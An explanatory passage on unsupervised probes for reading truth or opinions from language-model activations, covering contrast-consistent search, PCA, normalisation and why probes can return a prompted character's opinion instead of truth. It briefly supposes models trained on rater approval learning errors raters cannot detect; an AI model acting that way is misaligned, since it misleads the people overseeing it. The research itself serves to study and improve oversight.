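# Recovering stated and implied opinions from language models with unsupervised methods

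## What does it mean to read an opinion from a language model's activations?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. To make this prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can record these numbers and search them for information that may not appear in the model's written answers. For example, they have searched for truth, meaning a pattern in the activations that differs between correct and incorrect statements. They do this with a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a yes or a no.

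In 2022, a group at UC Berkeley and Peking University showed that a probe could often separate right answers from wrong ones without being given the correct answers. A year later, researchers at Google DeepMind added a fictional character called Alice and her opinions to the prompt (the text given to the model). Many of the probes then returned Alice's opinion instead of the right answer.

An opinion here is just someone's answer to a question with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. Reading an opinion from a language model's activations means finding a rule that turns the activations into answers that agree with that person's.

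### Activations and probes

Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that is the main model in the DeepMind experiments, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through 80 layers, each of which computes a new list for every token, mixing in information from the tokens before it. A single number in a list may not mean anything on its own.

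Researchers in this field usually keep only the activations of one layer at the last token. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token's activations can depend on the whole text, including an answer at the end. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the last layer by default. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, used layer 30 of Chinchilla and found that the choice of layer made little difference overall.

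The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each entry of the list $h$ by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$$

The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a text's activations lie. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what each layer of a network contributes. By 2021, probing had become a prominent way to analyse language models, though it had known limitations (Belinkov, *Probing Classifiers*). Work on probes has since moved closer to engineering. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses linear probes as a baseline for the more complex classifiers it proposes.

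Most probes are supervised, which means that somebody supplies the right answers during training. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) has a typical recipe. Take a set of sentences, each with a label of 0 or 1. Run each sentence through the model and record the activations at the last token. Then adjust $w$ and $b$ until the probe gives high probability to the correct labels, with a penalty on large weights. If the finished probe also does well on new sentences, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. (Whether the model makes any use of that information is a further question.)

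An unsupervised probe is trained on a model's activations without labels. Schouten and Bloem (2025) point out in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that one advantage is not having to assume that what the model treats as true agrees with what human labellers marked as true. But without labels, the method has to assume something about what the wanted feature looks like. According to *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025), a supervised probe reflects how easy it is to find a given feature in the activations at all, while an unsupervised one relies on the wanted feature being the most salient difference in the data, roughly the one that accounts for the most variation. If another feature is more salient, the probe can find that one instead, and there are no labels to correct it.

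### A contrast pair, and what normalisation removes

To make truth stand out, Burns and colleagues built what they called contrast pairs. Each pair consists of one question written out twice, once with each possible answer appended. Their own illustration starts from a one-line film review. The first text, $x^+$, is:

> Q: Is the sentiment of "I loved this movie." positive or negative? A: positive

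Its partner, $x^-$, differs in the last word:

> Q: Is the sentiment of "I loved this movie." positive or negative? A: negative

The researchers run the model on both texts and record the last-token activations, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$. The probe is trained without labels for which text is correct. The same construction works for any question with two mutually exclusive answers, such as "Are cats mammals?" followed by "Yes" or "No".

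The two texts differ in two ways, and only one of them is interesting. One text is true and the other false, but also one ends in "positive" and the other in "negative". A naive method would very likely find the appended word, which is the more glaring difference. So before training any probe, researchers normalise the two halves of the data separately. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues use,

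$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = \frac{\phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+}{\sigma^+}, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) = \frac{\phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-}{\sigma^-}$$

where $i$ numbers the questions, $\mu^+$ and $\sigma^+$ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations over all the texts ending in "positive", and $\mu^-$ and $\sigma^-$ are the same for the texts ending in "negative". Subtracting the mean is the part that matters. Burns and colleagues also rescaled, by a slightly different formula, but regarded that as less essential.

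A made-up example shows the idea. Suppose that one entry in the activations equals 10 when the text ends in "positive" and 2 when it ends in "negative", and that the model then adds 1 if the text is true and subtracts 1 if it is false. With one glowing review and one damning one, the entry takes these values before and after subtracting the means, which are 10 and 2:

| Review | Text ends in "positive" | Text ends in "negative" |
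|---|---|---|
| "I loved this movie." | 11 becomes +1 | 1 becomes −1 |
| "I hated this movie." | 9 becomes −1 | 3 becomes +1 |

Normalisation removes the large gap between the columns, which had obscured every other difference. The entry is then +1 for the true texts and −1 for the false ones, so a probe that separates high values from low ones also separates true texts from false ones, without using any labels.

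In real activations, normalisation only partly removes the difference between the two halves, according to Farquhar and colleagues. Even in the ideal case, subtracting an average removes only what is constant across one half of the data. Truth can remain because it varies from question to question, but so can any other feature that varies this way.

### Why do without labels?

Unsupervised methods are appealing for questions that people get wrong or can't answer, because people can't supply reliable labels for them. For questions like whether cats are mammals, labels are easy to get and supervised probes do better.

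Burns and colleagues argued that a language model trained to imitate human writing may learn to repeat common misconceptions, and that one trained to give answers human raters like may learn to make errors the raters can't detect. Both problems come from the training objective rather than a lack of ability, so they expected that larger models alone would not fix them. They proposed bypassing the model's output and looking in its activations for what they called latent knowledge.

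The wider research problem is called Eliciting Latent Knowledge. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits it to Paul Christiano and his organisation ARC, and explains that if a system ever has information that people lack, people have no sure way to recover it.

A supervised probe depends on human labels, and a person can label only what she believes. Her labels work when she is right and the model has the same information. When she is mistaken, they train the probe to reproduce her mistake, and a probe that predicts human judgement perfectly looks, by those labels, like a perfect truth detector. Farquhar and colleagues separate a practical difficulty from a conceptual one. In practice, accurate labels are especially hard to get for a system that outperforms human experts. Conceptually, nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people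 know or what they think the model knows. In *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk on the same work, Varma (2024) added that labels tend to be missing exactly where the risk is higher, because it is easier to measure how well a strong system performs than to find out why.

One compromise is to train a probe on easy questions with reliable labels and hope that it carries over to hard ones. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this alongside methods that use no labels, on data chosen to be difficult in realistic ways. No technique did reliably well, so neither approach has made the other redundant. Researchers are still working on label-free methods. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, reported a newer label-free algorithm that is competitive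 with training on human labels for common misconceptions and for checking mathematical solutions.

### What the 2022 paper found

Burns and colleagues stated that they aimed to answer yes-no questions correctly from unlabelled activations alone. They reasoned that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and that few other features in a model would share this logical structure. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe to give outputs that fit that structure.

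They tried it on six models and ten datasets, covering film and product reviews, news topics, story endings, common-sense reasoning and other tasks. CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%. For comparison they also used the models in the ordinary way, picking whichever answer a model rated as more probable, with a correction for any general lean towards one answer. That gave 67.2%. A supervised probe, which they treated as a ceiling, reached 83.7%. (The averages leave out one of the six models, T0, because its developers had already trained it on nine of the ten datasets.)

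A gain of four points is modest, and on one model, RoBERTa, CCS did slightly worse than the ordinary method. The scoring was also a little generous. An unsupervised probe sorts questions into two groups without identifying which group means "yes", and Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. The result was interesting mainly because CCS was trained without labels.

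A second experiment addressed the original worry more directly. Burns and colleagues began the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, to try to mislead the models. This had little effect on most of them. For UnifiedQA, though, accuracy from the model's own outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues noted that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy just by being unlike the text the model was trained on. The result therefore doesn't establish that the absurd answers misled the model's outputs while its activations kept track of the truth.

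### Whose answer does the probe return?

None of these tests used a prompt in which a person answers the question at issue incorrectly. Such a prompt makes "the answer" ambiguous.

A character can have an opinion in a prompt in two ways. A stated opinion is her answer to the very question being asked, written out in the text. For example, after a film review the prompt contains the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive", and then comes the question of what the sentiment is. An implied opinion is an answer that the prompt never gives for this question but that follows from what it tells about her. Suppose that earlier in the prompt Alice refuses to classify anything as a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Now comes a text about a bank, with the choices "Company" and "Animal". Nobody has written down her answer, but it has to be "Animal". (Farquhar and colleagues call these explicit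 and implicit opinions.)

Suppose a prompt contains the review "I loved this movie." and says that Alice thinks it is negative. A probe applied to this prompt might return the right answer ("positive", according to the dataset), Alice's answer ("negative"), or the model's own view, if the model has one. Researchers disagree about whether language models know or believe anything. Farquhar and colleagues use "knowledge" as shorthand for the real-world information encoded in a model's weights, and they care that something in those weights leads to consistently successful predictions. On a review this simple, one would expect the model's own view to match the right answer, but no dataset lists a model's own views to check this against.

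Such lists exist for the right answers and for Alice's, so researchers can score the same probe twice. Its ground-truth accuracy is the share of questions on which it agrees with the dataset's label. Its opinion accuracy, which Farquhar and colleagues call "Alice Accuracy", is the share on which it agrees with Alice. In their tests with stated opinions, Farquhar and colleagues chose Alice's view of each review at random, so she is right about half the time. A probe that always agrees with the dataset's label will therefore have a ground-truth accuracy of 100% and an opinion accuracy of about 50%. A probe that always agrees with Alice will have the reverse, and one that guesses at random will score about 50% on both.

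The Alice who avoids companies answers correctly on every other topic. On those topics, a probe's accuracy equals its agreement with Alice, so we can't use the two scores to tell whether it predicts the correct answer or hers. On texts about companies, she always picks the wrong one of two choices, so the two scores add up to 100%. For example, a probe that gets 20% of the company questions right agrees with Alice on the other 80%.

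## How do the unsupervised methods turn activations into answers?

The unsupervised methods all start from the normalised activations for the two halves of each contrast pair. Each method finds a pattern in these activations and uses it to sort the questions into two groups. CCS fits its outputs to behave like the probabilities of a statement and its negation. The PCA method finds the direction in which the differences between the halves vary most, while k-means finds the cleanest split in those differences.

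### CCS, step by step

CCS uses the linear probe described above, with weights $w$ and a constant $b$. The weights start as random numbers, so the probe's first outputs are meaningless. Training then gradually adjusts $w$ and $b$ to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from what the researchers want.

Take the question "Are cats mammals?". Write $p^+$ for the probe's output on the text that ends in "Yes" and $p^-$ for its output on the text that ends in "No". If these are the probabilities that each text is true, they should add up to one. The consistency loss measures how badly they miss:

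$$L_{\text{cons}} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2$$

A probe can bring this to zero without any information, by giving 0.5 for every text. To rule that out, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which is small only if at least one of the two outputs is close to zero:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The probe that always gives 0.5 has a confidence loss of 0.25. The confidence loss wouldn't be enough by itself either, because a probe that gives 0 for every text has a confidence loss of zero, although its consistency loss is 1. CCS adds the two losses for each pair and averages the sums over all training pairs.

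Suppose the probe gives 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". The outputs add up to 1.1, which is 0.1 more than 1, so the consistency loss is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The smaller output is 0.2, so the confidence loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The pair's total loss is 0.05.

After training, the probe gives two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. In the example, these are 0.9 and 0.8. CCS averages them to get 0.85, which is above 0.5, so it puts the question in the "Yes" group. This assumes that a high output means "true", which is a separate problem.

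Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, showed that this last step simplifies. The average is above 0.5 exactly when $p^+$ is larger than $p^-$. The sigmoid turns larger totals into larger outputs, and the constant $b$ is the same in both totals, so it cancels. The rule becomes

$$w \cdot \left(\tilde{\phi}(x^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x^-)\right) > 0$$

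The answer depends only on the difference between the two halves. Suppose $w \cdot \tilde{\phi}$ is +5 for "Yes" and +3 for "No" on a question whose answer is yes, and −5 for "Yes" and −3 for "No" on a question whose answer is no. No single cut-off separates the true texts (+5 and −3) from the false ones (+3 and −5). But the differences are +2 and −2, and their signs give the right answer to both questions.

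Fry and colleagues also advise against treating the outputs as probabilities. Using yes-no questions about short passages, they trained CCS probes on the two parts of UnifiedQA: the encoder, which processes the input, and the decoder, which produces the answer. The encoder probe's outputs looked much more confident, but its accuracy was 52.3%, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe. So an averaged prediction of 0.85 does not mean the answer has an 85% chance of being "Yes".

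### A downward bias in the original loss

The original confidence loss falls when an output is near 0, but not when an output is near 1. This pulls the outputs downwards. The effect is easiest to see for a probe that gives the same output $k$ for every text. Its loss is

$$(2k - 1)^2 + k^2 = 5k^2 - 4k + 1$$

which is lowest at $k = 0.4$, where it equals 0.2. At $k = 0.6$ the loss is 0.4, although 0.6 is just as far from 0.5.

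There is no particular reason to want this bias, so Farquhar and colleagues replaced the confidence loss with a symmetric one:

$$L_{\text{conf}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{p^+, p^-, 1 - p^+, 1 - p^-\}^2$$

With the correction, a constant probe has the same loss at 0.4 as at 0.6. The correction also changes the loss for ordinary pairs. The original formula gives a total loss of 0.05 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 but 0.02 for outputs of 0.8 and 0.1, even though both pairs have sums 0.1 away from one. The symmetric formula gives 0.02 for both. Farquhar and colleagues used the symmetric version in all their experiments.

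### The PCA method and k-means

If a CCS probe's answers depend only on the differences between the activations for the two texts in a pair, one could also look for structure in those differences directly. Burns and colleagues reasoned that the two texts are almost identical except that one is true and the other false, so the main difference between their activations should relate to truth.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard technique for finding the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. The PCA method first computes the difference for each question,

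$$d_i = \tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-)$$

and then finds the direction $u$, of length one, for which the variance of $u \cdot d_i$ is largest. This is the top principal component. Questions with $u \cdot d_i$ above zero form one group and the rest form the other. Zero is a natural cut-off because normalisation gives both halves an average of zero, so their differences also average zero. In the earlier example with two film reviews, the difference is +2 for "I loved this movie." and −2 for "I hated this movie.", so the method puts them in different groups. Burns and colleagues call it contrastive representation clustering by the top principal component, or CRC-TPC.

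K-means splits the same differences into two clusters. It starts with two centres and assigns each difference to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of the differences assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. Farquhar and colleagues found that k-means and PCA performed similarly in all their experiments.

PCA has a weakness, which is that variance depends on scale. A network could store a feature as large or small numbers and compensate in the next layer without changing its behaviour. Burns and colleagues therefore tried bimodal salience search, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups, regardless of scale. Its average accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 70.1% for PCA and 71.2% for CCS.

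### Which group means "true"?

Training an unsupervised probe doesn't determine its orientation, meaning which of its outputs counts as "true", so somebody has to choose it. A probe that gives 1 for every true text and 0 for every false one has a CCS loss of zero, but so does a probe that does the opposite. Similarly, the sign of a principal component and the numbering of clusters are arbitrary.

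Like Burns and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues usually kept whichever orientation was more accurate, a step they called "truth-disambiguation". This step uses labels, but only to choose between two options for each probe. The choice can still matter a lot. For example, if a probe is right about animals and wrong about companies, orienting it using questions about companies will make it appear right about companies and wrong about animals.

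Burns and colleagues also described a way to tell without labels which group is the true one. Suppose a probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are reptiles" in different groups. If the grouping follows truth, one statement is true and the other false, so "Cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" must be false. The group the probe puts this combined statement in is therefore the false one. They claimed only that this should work in principle, provided the model can handle such combinations.

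Researchers also use labels when they choose training questions. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that both answers were correct equally often, which requires knowing the correct answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (Angsten and Hays, 2023) showed that unbalanced training data can harm CCS and similar methods.

Normalisation may be one reason. In the film review example, suppose that every review is positive. Then every text ending in "positive" is true, so its entry is always 11, and every text ending in "negative" is false, so its entry is always 1. Subtracting the averages leaves zero everywhere, which removes the information about truth. If 90% of the reviews are positive, some of this information survives, but the variance due to truth falls from 1 to 0.36 (before any rescaling). Another feature could then more easily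 become the largest source of variation.

### A ceiling and a floor

Researchers judge an unsupervised probe by comparing it with a probe trained on labels and an untrained probe. The labeled probe serves as a ceiling and uses logistic regression, a standard supervised method. It is trained on the activations for both halves of each pair, together with the correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues reported its accuracy on the questions they trained it on, which tends to make the ceiling look higher than it would be on new questions. Burns and colleagues tested theirs on held-out questions.

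The minimum baseline is an untrained linear probe with random weights. A recent benchmark described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog uses the same kind of baseline, drawing the weights uniformly from all possible directions.

One might expect random probes to score 50%, but they often do better. Fry and colleagues compared several methods on five datasets, using activations from three models. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

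| Activations | Random probe | CCS | PCA method | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, encoder | 63.6 | 68.6 | 73.8 | 88.4 |
| UnifiedQA, decoder | 62.9 | 83.1 | 75.3 | 91.4 |
| DeBERTa | 72.9 | 77.4 | 86.1 | 91.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 56.0 | 55.1 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| Average | 63.9 | 71.1 | 73.1 | 86.7 |

The random probe's score depends on orientation. A random direction and its exact opposite are equally likely, and if one answers 70% of the questions correctly, the other answers 30% correctly. Without labels to choose between them, random probes would average 50%. If the better orientation is chosen each time, both score 70%. With this choice, a random probe on DeBERTa scores only 4.5 points below CCS. A random direction through the differences therefore often carries a good deal of information about the right answers, and this information comes from the contrast pairs rather than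 from training the probe.

### How much does the consistency idea add?

CCS combines contrast pairs with a loss based on the logic of truth. In *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, Emmons (2023) noted that other researchers usually credited the loss for the method's success and hardly ever mentioned the pairs. Emmons argued that the pairs account for almost all of that success, because PCA on the differences between the paired activations does nearly as well. According to Farquhar and colleagues' summary of this comparison, PCA is about 97–98% as effective as CCS in the data from Burns and colleagues.

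That percentage slightly overstates PCA's performance relative to CCS, because guessing gives 50%. Above that baseline, PCA gained 20.1 points and CCS gained 21.2, or about 5% more. The average also leaves out T0, which was already trained on most of the datasets and on which CCS reached 77.6% and PCA 65.3%. But PCA beat CCS in three of the four rows of the table above. Neither method wins consistently, which supports Emmons's view that the choice of loss matters less than the pairs.

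Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether CCS and PCA give the same answers to the same questions. If two methods are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 68% of the questions, with both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent mistakes would predict in every case they examined. They took this as a sign that the consistency condition has little effect. The evidence is only suggestive, because any two reasonable methods might fail on the same difficult questions.

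The weights themselves are less alike. Fry and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.17 between the CCS and PCA directions, compared with 0.78 between different runs of CCS, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Two probes can have different weights and still give similar answers, for example if their weights differ mostly along directions in which the activations barely vary.

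A formula in Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, helps explain why the methods are related. Choose any direction, and let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of the two halves of a pair along it. After normalisation, both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = \underbrace{E(X^2) + E(Y^2)}_{\text{confidence}} \; \underbrace{- \, 2E(XY)}_{\text{consistency}}$$

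where $E$ denotes an average over all the pairs. The first part is large when the halves lie far from zero, which is also what a probe needs to give outputs near 0 or 1. The second part is positive when the halves tend to lie on opposite sides of zero, which is roughly what the consistency loss requires. PCA looks for the direction in which the whole expression is largest. So although Farquhar and colleagues describe PCA as ignoring the consistency structure entirely, it does favour directions in which the halves are opposed. The correspondence is loose, since the CCS loss also passes everything through a sigmoid, but it gives both methods a tendency towards high-variance directions.

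Schouten and Bloem tested the two parts of the CCS loss separately. They trained probes on Llama-2-7b using the five datasets on which ordinary CCS had worked well, with accuracies from 87% to 100%. Average accuracy on these datasets was between 81% and 100% with the confidence loss alone, and between 60% and 70% with the consistency loss alone.

This suggests that the confidence loss does more than stop the probe from giving 0.5 every time. Schouten and Bloem tried to prevent that in other ways, by fixing the length of the weight vector and removing directions in which the training data did not vary at all, but the consistency loss alone still reached only 58% to 77%. They concluded that the confidence loss also favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, because a probe with weights of a fixed length can give outputs close to 0 or 1 only along such directions. On film reviews,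 probes trained with the confidence loss alone did point towards the top principal components of the activations, while those trained with the consistency loss alone had almost no overlap with them. A probe along a direction with little variation can satisfy the consistency loss whatever the text contains, because both outputs stay near 0.5 and so add up to about one.

The consistency requirement can still help when the direction with the most variance is the wrong one. Suppose each half of a pair has variance $v$ along some direction. The difference between the halves has variance $4v$ if they are exact opposites and $2v$ if they are unrelated. PCA can therefore rank a direction with unrelated halves above one with opposite halves if the variance of each half is more than twice as large along the unrelated direction. The CCS loss penalizes such a direction because the outputs for the two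 halves will often fail to add up to one.

Schouten and Bloem found a possible case of this when they used activations from the full stop after the answer instead of from the answer itself. On three datasets (comparisons, the locations of cities, and Amazon reviews), PCA scored between 51% and 56%, while the typical CCS probe scored between 92% and 98%. The differences contained a direction that predicted truth, but it was the second or fourth principal component rather than the first. They thought PCA had probably picked a direction with high overall variance.

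Fry and colleagues connect CCS and PCA through an alternative loss that rewards a large difference between the halves along a direction and penalises a large sum. With no penalty on the sum, the loss reduces to PCA. With a suitable penalty, it finds directions much closer to those of CCS, with an average cosine similarity of 0.63. When they chose the penalty for accuracy instead, average accuracy rose to 75.6%, above both CCS and PCA in the table, but this required labels.

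These formulas don't refer to truth. The two halves of a pair differ in whether the appended answer is correct, but also in whether it matches Alice's answer. If the activations vary more with the match to Alice, PCA will tend to group the questions by her opinion, and the confidence loss pushes CCS toward the same grouping.

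## Why can a probe built to find truth return an opinion?

Burns and colleagues expected CCS to find truth because they thought few other features would behave like the probabilities of a statement and its negation. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes/no property of the questions can behave this way, and Alice's opinion is one such property. The proof doesn't show that training will find her opinion. That depends on how the language model represents the prompt, especially whether its activations record that an answer matches hers.

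### Any yes/no property can reach zero loss

Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question $q_i$. For example, $h$ could be 1 when Alice thinks the review is positive, when the review has an even number of words, or when a coin lands heads. Now define a probe by

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

Farquhar and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that this probe has a CCS loss of zero, the lowest possible, and that it answers every question $q_i$ with $h(q_i)$.

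To prove it, put the two outputs into the loss. The consistency loss is

$$\left[h(q_i) - \left(1 - (1 - h(q_i))\right)\right]^2 = \left[h(q_i) - h(q_i)\right]^2 = 0$$

and the confidence loss is

$$\min\{h(q_i),\, 1 - h(q_i)\}^2 = 0$$

because $h(q_i)$ is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers in the brackets is always 0. The symmetric version of the confidence loss is zero for the same reason. Finally, the probe's two estimates that the answer is yes, $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$, both equal $h(q_i)$. Their average is therefore $h(q_i)$ too, which completes the proof.

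Suppose the review is "I loved this movie." and Alice thinks it is negative, so $h = 0$. The probe gives 0 for the text ending in "positive" and 1 for the text ending in "negative". These outputs add up to one and are as confident as possible. A perfect truth probe would give the same two outputs for a negative review.

With only 20 questions there are $2^{20}$ such rules, about a million, and they all tie for the lowest loss. One of them gives the correct answer to every question. Another assigns 1 to every question, and its probe only detects which word ends the text. Normalisation is meant to remove that rule, but it leaves most of the others.

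### Flipping a probe's answers without changing its loss

A real probe never reaches a loss of exactly zero, because the sigmoid only gives numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Theorem 2 shows that even then, a probe that tracks truth is not guaranteed a lower loss than one that tracks something else.

Take any probe $p$, and let $f_p(q_i)$ be its answer to each question (1 if the averaged prediction is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise). Let $g$ be any other rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. Where $f_p$ and $g$ agree, leave the probe's outputs alone. Where they disagree, replace each of the two outputs by one minus itself. In symbols, the new probe is

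$$p'(x_i^{\pm}) = p(x_i^{\pm}) \oplus \left[f_p(q_i) \oplus g(q_i)\right], \qquad \text{where } u \oplus v = (1-u)v + (1-v)u$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for exclusive or (XOR). When $u$ and $v$ are each 0 or 1, $u \oplus v$ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. By Theorem 2, $p'$ has the same loss as $p$ but gives the answers $g$.

For example, take the earlier outputs of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", which have an averaged prediction of 0.85. If $g$ is 0 for this question, the new probe gives 0.1 and 0.8, and its averaged prediction is 0.15. The sum of the outputs was 0.1 above one and is now 0.1 below it, so the consistency loss is still 0.01. The output closest to either 0 or 1 was 0.1 away from it and still is, so the symmetric confidence loss is also still 0.01. The answer has changed from yes to no at no cost. (The theorem needs the symmetric loss, since the original one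 is lower for the flipped outputs.)

Together, the theorems undermine the argument that CCS should find truth because truth has a special logical structure. They don't contradict the accuracies that Burns and colleagues measured. If CCS often finds truth, the cause must be what Farquhar and colleagues call inductive biases, meaning whatever makes training settle on one solution over others with the same loss. These could depend on the prompt, the model or the training algorithm.

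### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems show only that suitable probes exist. The probes in the experiments are linear, and probably no weighted sum of the activations reveals whether a review has an even number of words. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't show that a probe of the kind they train can express a given rule, or that training would find it.

Requiring a probe to be linear may not rule out much on a small dataset. Schouten and Bloem point out that the dataset can easily have fewer texts than each activation vector has entries. A linear probe then usually has enough free weights to produce nearly any pattern of answers on its training questions. But we would expect a probe that has only memorised an arbitrary pattern to do no better than chance on new questions. A linear probe can return Alice's opinion on new questions only if some direction in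 the activations tracks her opinion across questions.

### How can a sentence that is the same in both texts separate them?

Such a direction would not obviously help, because the sentence "Alice thinks it is negative" appears in both halves of the contrast pair. A probe that only detected this sentence would give the same output twice, for example 0.99 and 0.99. These add up to 1.98 rather than 1, so the consistency loss would be 0.96, far worse than the loss of 0.25 for a probe that always gives 0.5. The PCA method and k-means seem even less able to find her opinion, since they use only the difference between the two halves, which cancels anything equal in both.

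In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) recalls doubting, in the paper's online discussion, that some of its results were possible. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, replied that the model also represents an XOR feature, which depends on whether two other properties agree or differ.

Here, the two properties are the appended answer and Alice's answer. Alice's opinion is the same in both halves of the pair, but only one half agrees with it. If she thinks the review is negative, that is the text ending in "negative". When $h$ is Alice's opinion, the probe in Theorem 1 outputs 1 for the text that agrees with her and 0 for the text that disagrees.

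Truth in a contrast pair is also an XOR. Both halves contain the same review, but the appended answer matches it in only one. In the comments on Marks's post, Shah remarked that the hope behind CCS was that truth is a basic feature of the activations, even though it is an XOR in a contrast pair. A method that looks for differences between the halves can't exclude agreement with Alice for being an XOR, because that would exclude truth too.

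A probe can predict Alice's stated opinion perfectly without showing that the model represents her as a person with beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that their results would look the same if the probe detected only whether the prompt repeated one word, "positive" or "negative", or used both.

### A worked example with four numbers

Let $s$ be the appended answer, $a$ Alice's opinion and $t$ the actual sentiment of the review. Each is +1 for positive and −1 for negative. With this coding, the product of two of them is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so multiplication does the work of XOR. Suppose that a very small model has just four numbers in its activations:

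$$\phi = (s,\; a,\; 3sa,\; st)$$

The third entry records whether the appended answer matches Alice's, and the fourth records whether it is correct. The factor of 3 makes the match with Alice more salient.

In the texts ending in "positive", $s = +1$, so the activations are $(1, a, 3a, t)$. In the texts ending in "negative", $s = -1$, so they are $(-1, a, -3a, -t)$. Suppose the reviews are evenly split between positive and negative and Alice's opinions are random. Then $a$ and $t$ both average zero, and the two halves have the means $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(-1, 0, 0, 0)$. Subtracting the means gives

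$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = (0,\; a,\; 3a,\; t), \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = (0,\; a,\; -3a,\; -t)$$

and the difference between them is

$$d = (0,\; 0,\; 6a,\; 2t)$$

Normalisation has removed the appended answer, and Alice's own entry has cancelled because it was the same in both halves. Only the two XOR features remain. There are four kinds of question:

| Alice's opinion | Review | Difference $d$ |
|---|---|---|
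| positive | positive | (0, 0, 6, 2) |
| positive | negative | (0, 0, 6, −2) |
| negative | positive | (0, 0, −6, 2) |
| negative | negative | (0, 0, −6, −2) |

The variance is 36 along the third entry and 4 along the fourth, so PCA picks the third and groups the questions by whether Alice thinks the review is positive or negative. The same split is best for k-means because it leaves each point at a squared distance of 4 from the centre of its group, compared with 36 for a split by the correct answer. If the factor of 3 were smaller than 1, both methods would split the questions by the correct answer instead.

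For CCS, the two XOR entries are equally consistent, because the halves of every pair lie at opposite distances from zero. They differ in how confident the probe's outputs are for weights of a given size. Here is the symmetric CCS loss for a probe that gives a weight of 1 to one entry and ignores the rest:

| Entry used by the probe | Output for the two halves when the entry's property is +1 | Loss |
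|---|---|---|
| $a$ (Alice's opinion) | 0.73 and 0.73 | 0.286 |
| $3sa$ (answer matches Alice's) | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.002 |
| $st$ (answer is correct) | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.072 |

The truth probe can match the loss of 0.002 if its weight grows from 1 to 3. With unlimited weights, both losses approach zero, consistent with Theorem 1. But training starts with small random weights and runs for a limited time, so the entry that gives confident outputs sooner has an advantage, though not a decisive one, because the random starting weights may already favour truth.

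Schouten and Bloem propose looking for directions in which the sum of the two halves is small relative to the size of the halves, so that high variance alone isn't rewarded. In the example, this criterion excludes Alice's own entry, whose sum is $2a$, but keeps both XOR entries, whose sums are exactly zero. It would therefore show that there are two contrasting features, but not which one is truth.

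### Why normalisation doesn't remove the opinion

The match with Alice survives normalisation because her opinion varies from question to question. If she thought that every review was positive, the third entry would be 3 in every text ending in "positive" and −3 in every text ending in "negative". Subtracting the two means would remove it completely. (Cluster normalisation, a remedy from Laurito and colleagues, exploits this by subtracting separate means for groups of similar questions.)

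The example leaves out the other part of normalisation, which is dividing each entry by its standard deviation. That step would change the result here. The third entry has a standard deviation of 3 and the fourth has one of 1, so dividing would leave differences of $2a$ and $2t$, and PCA would not favour either.

This works only because each feature has an entry to itself. In a real model, a feature is usually spread over many entries, and each entry mixes several features. Suppose instead that the two XOR features share two entries:

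$$(3sa + st,\;\; 3sa - st)$$

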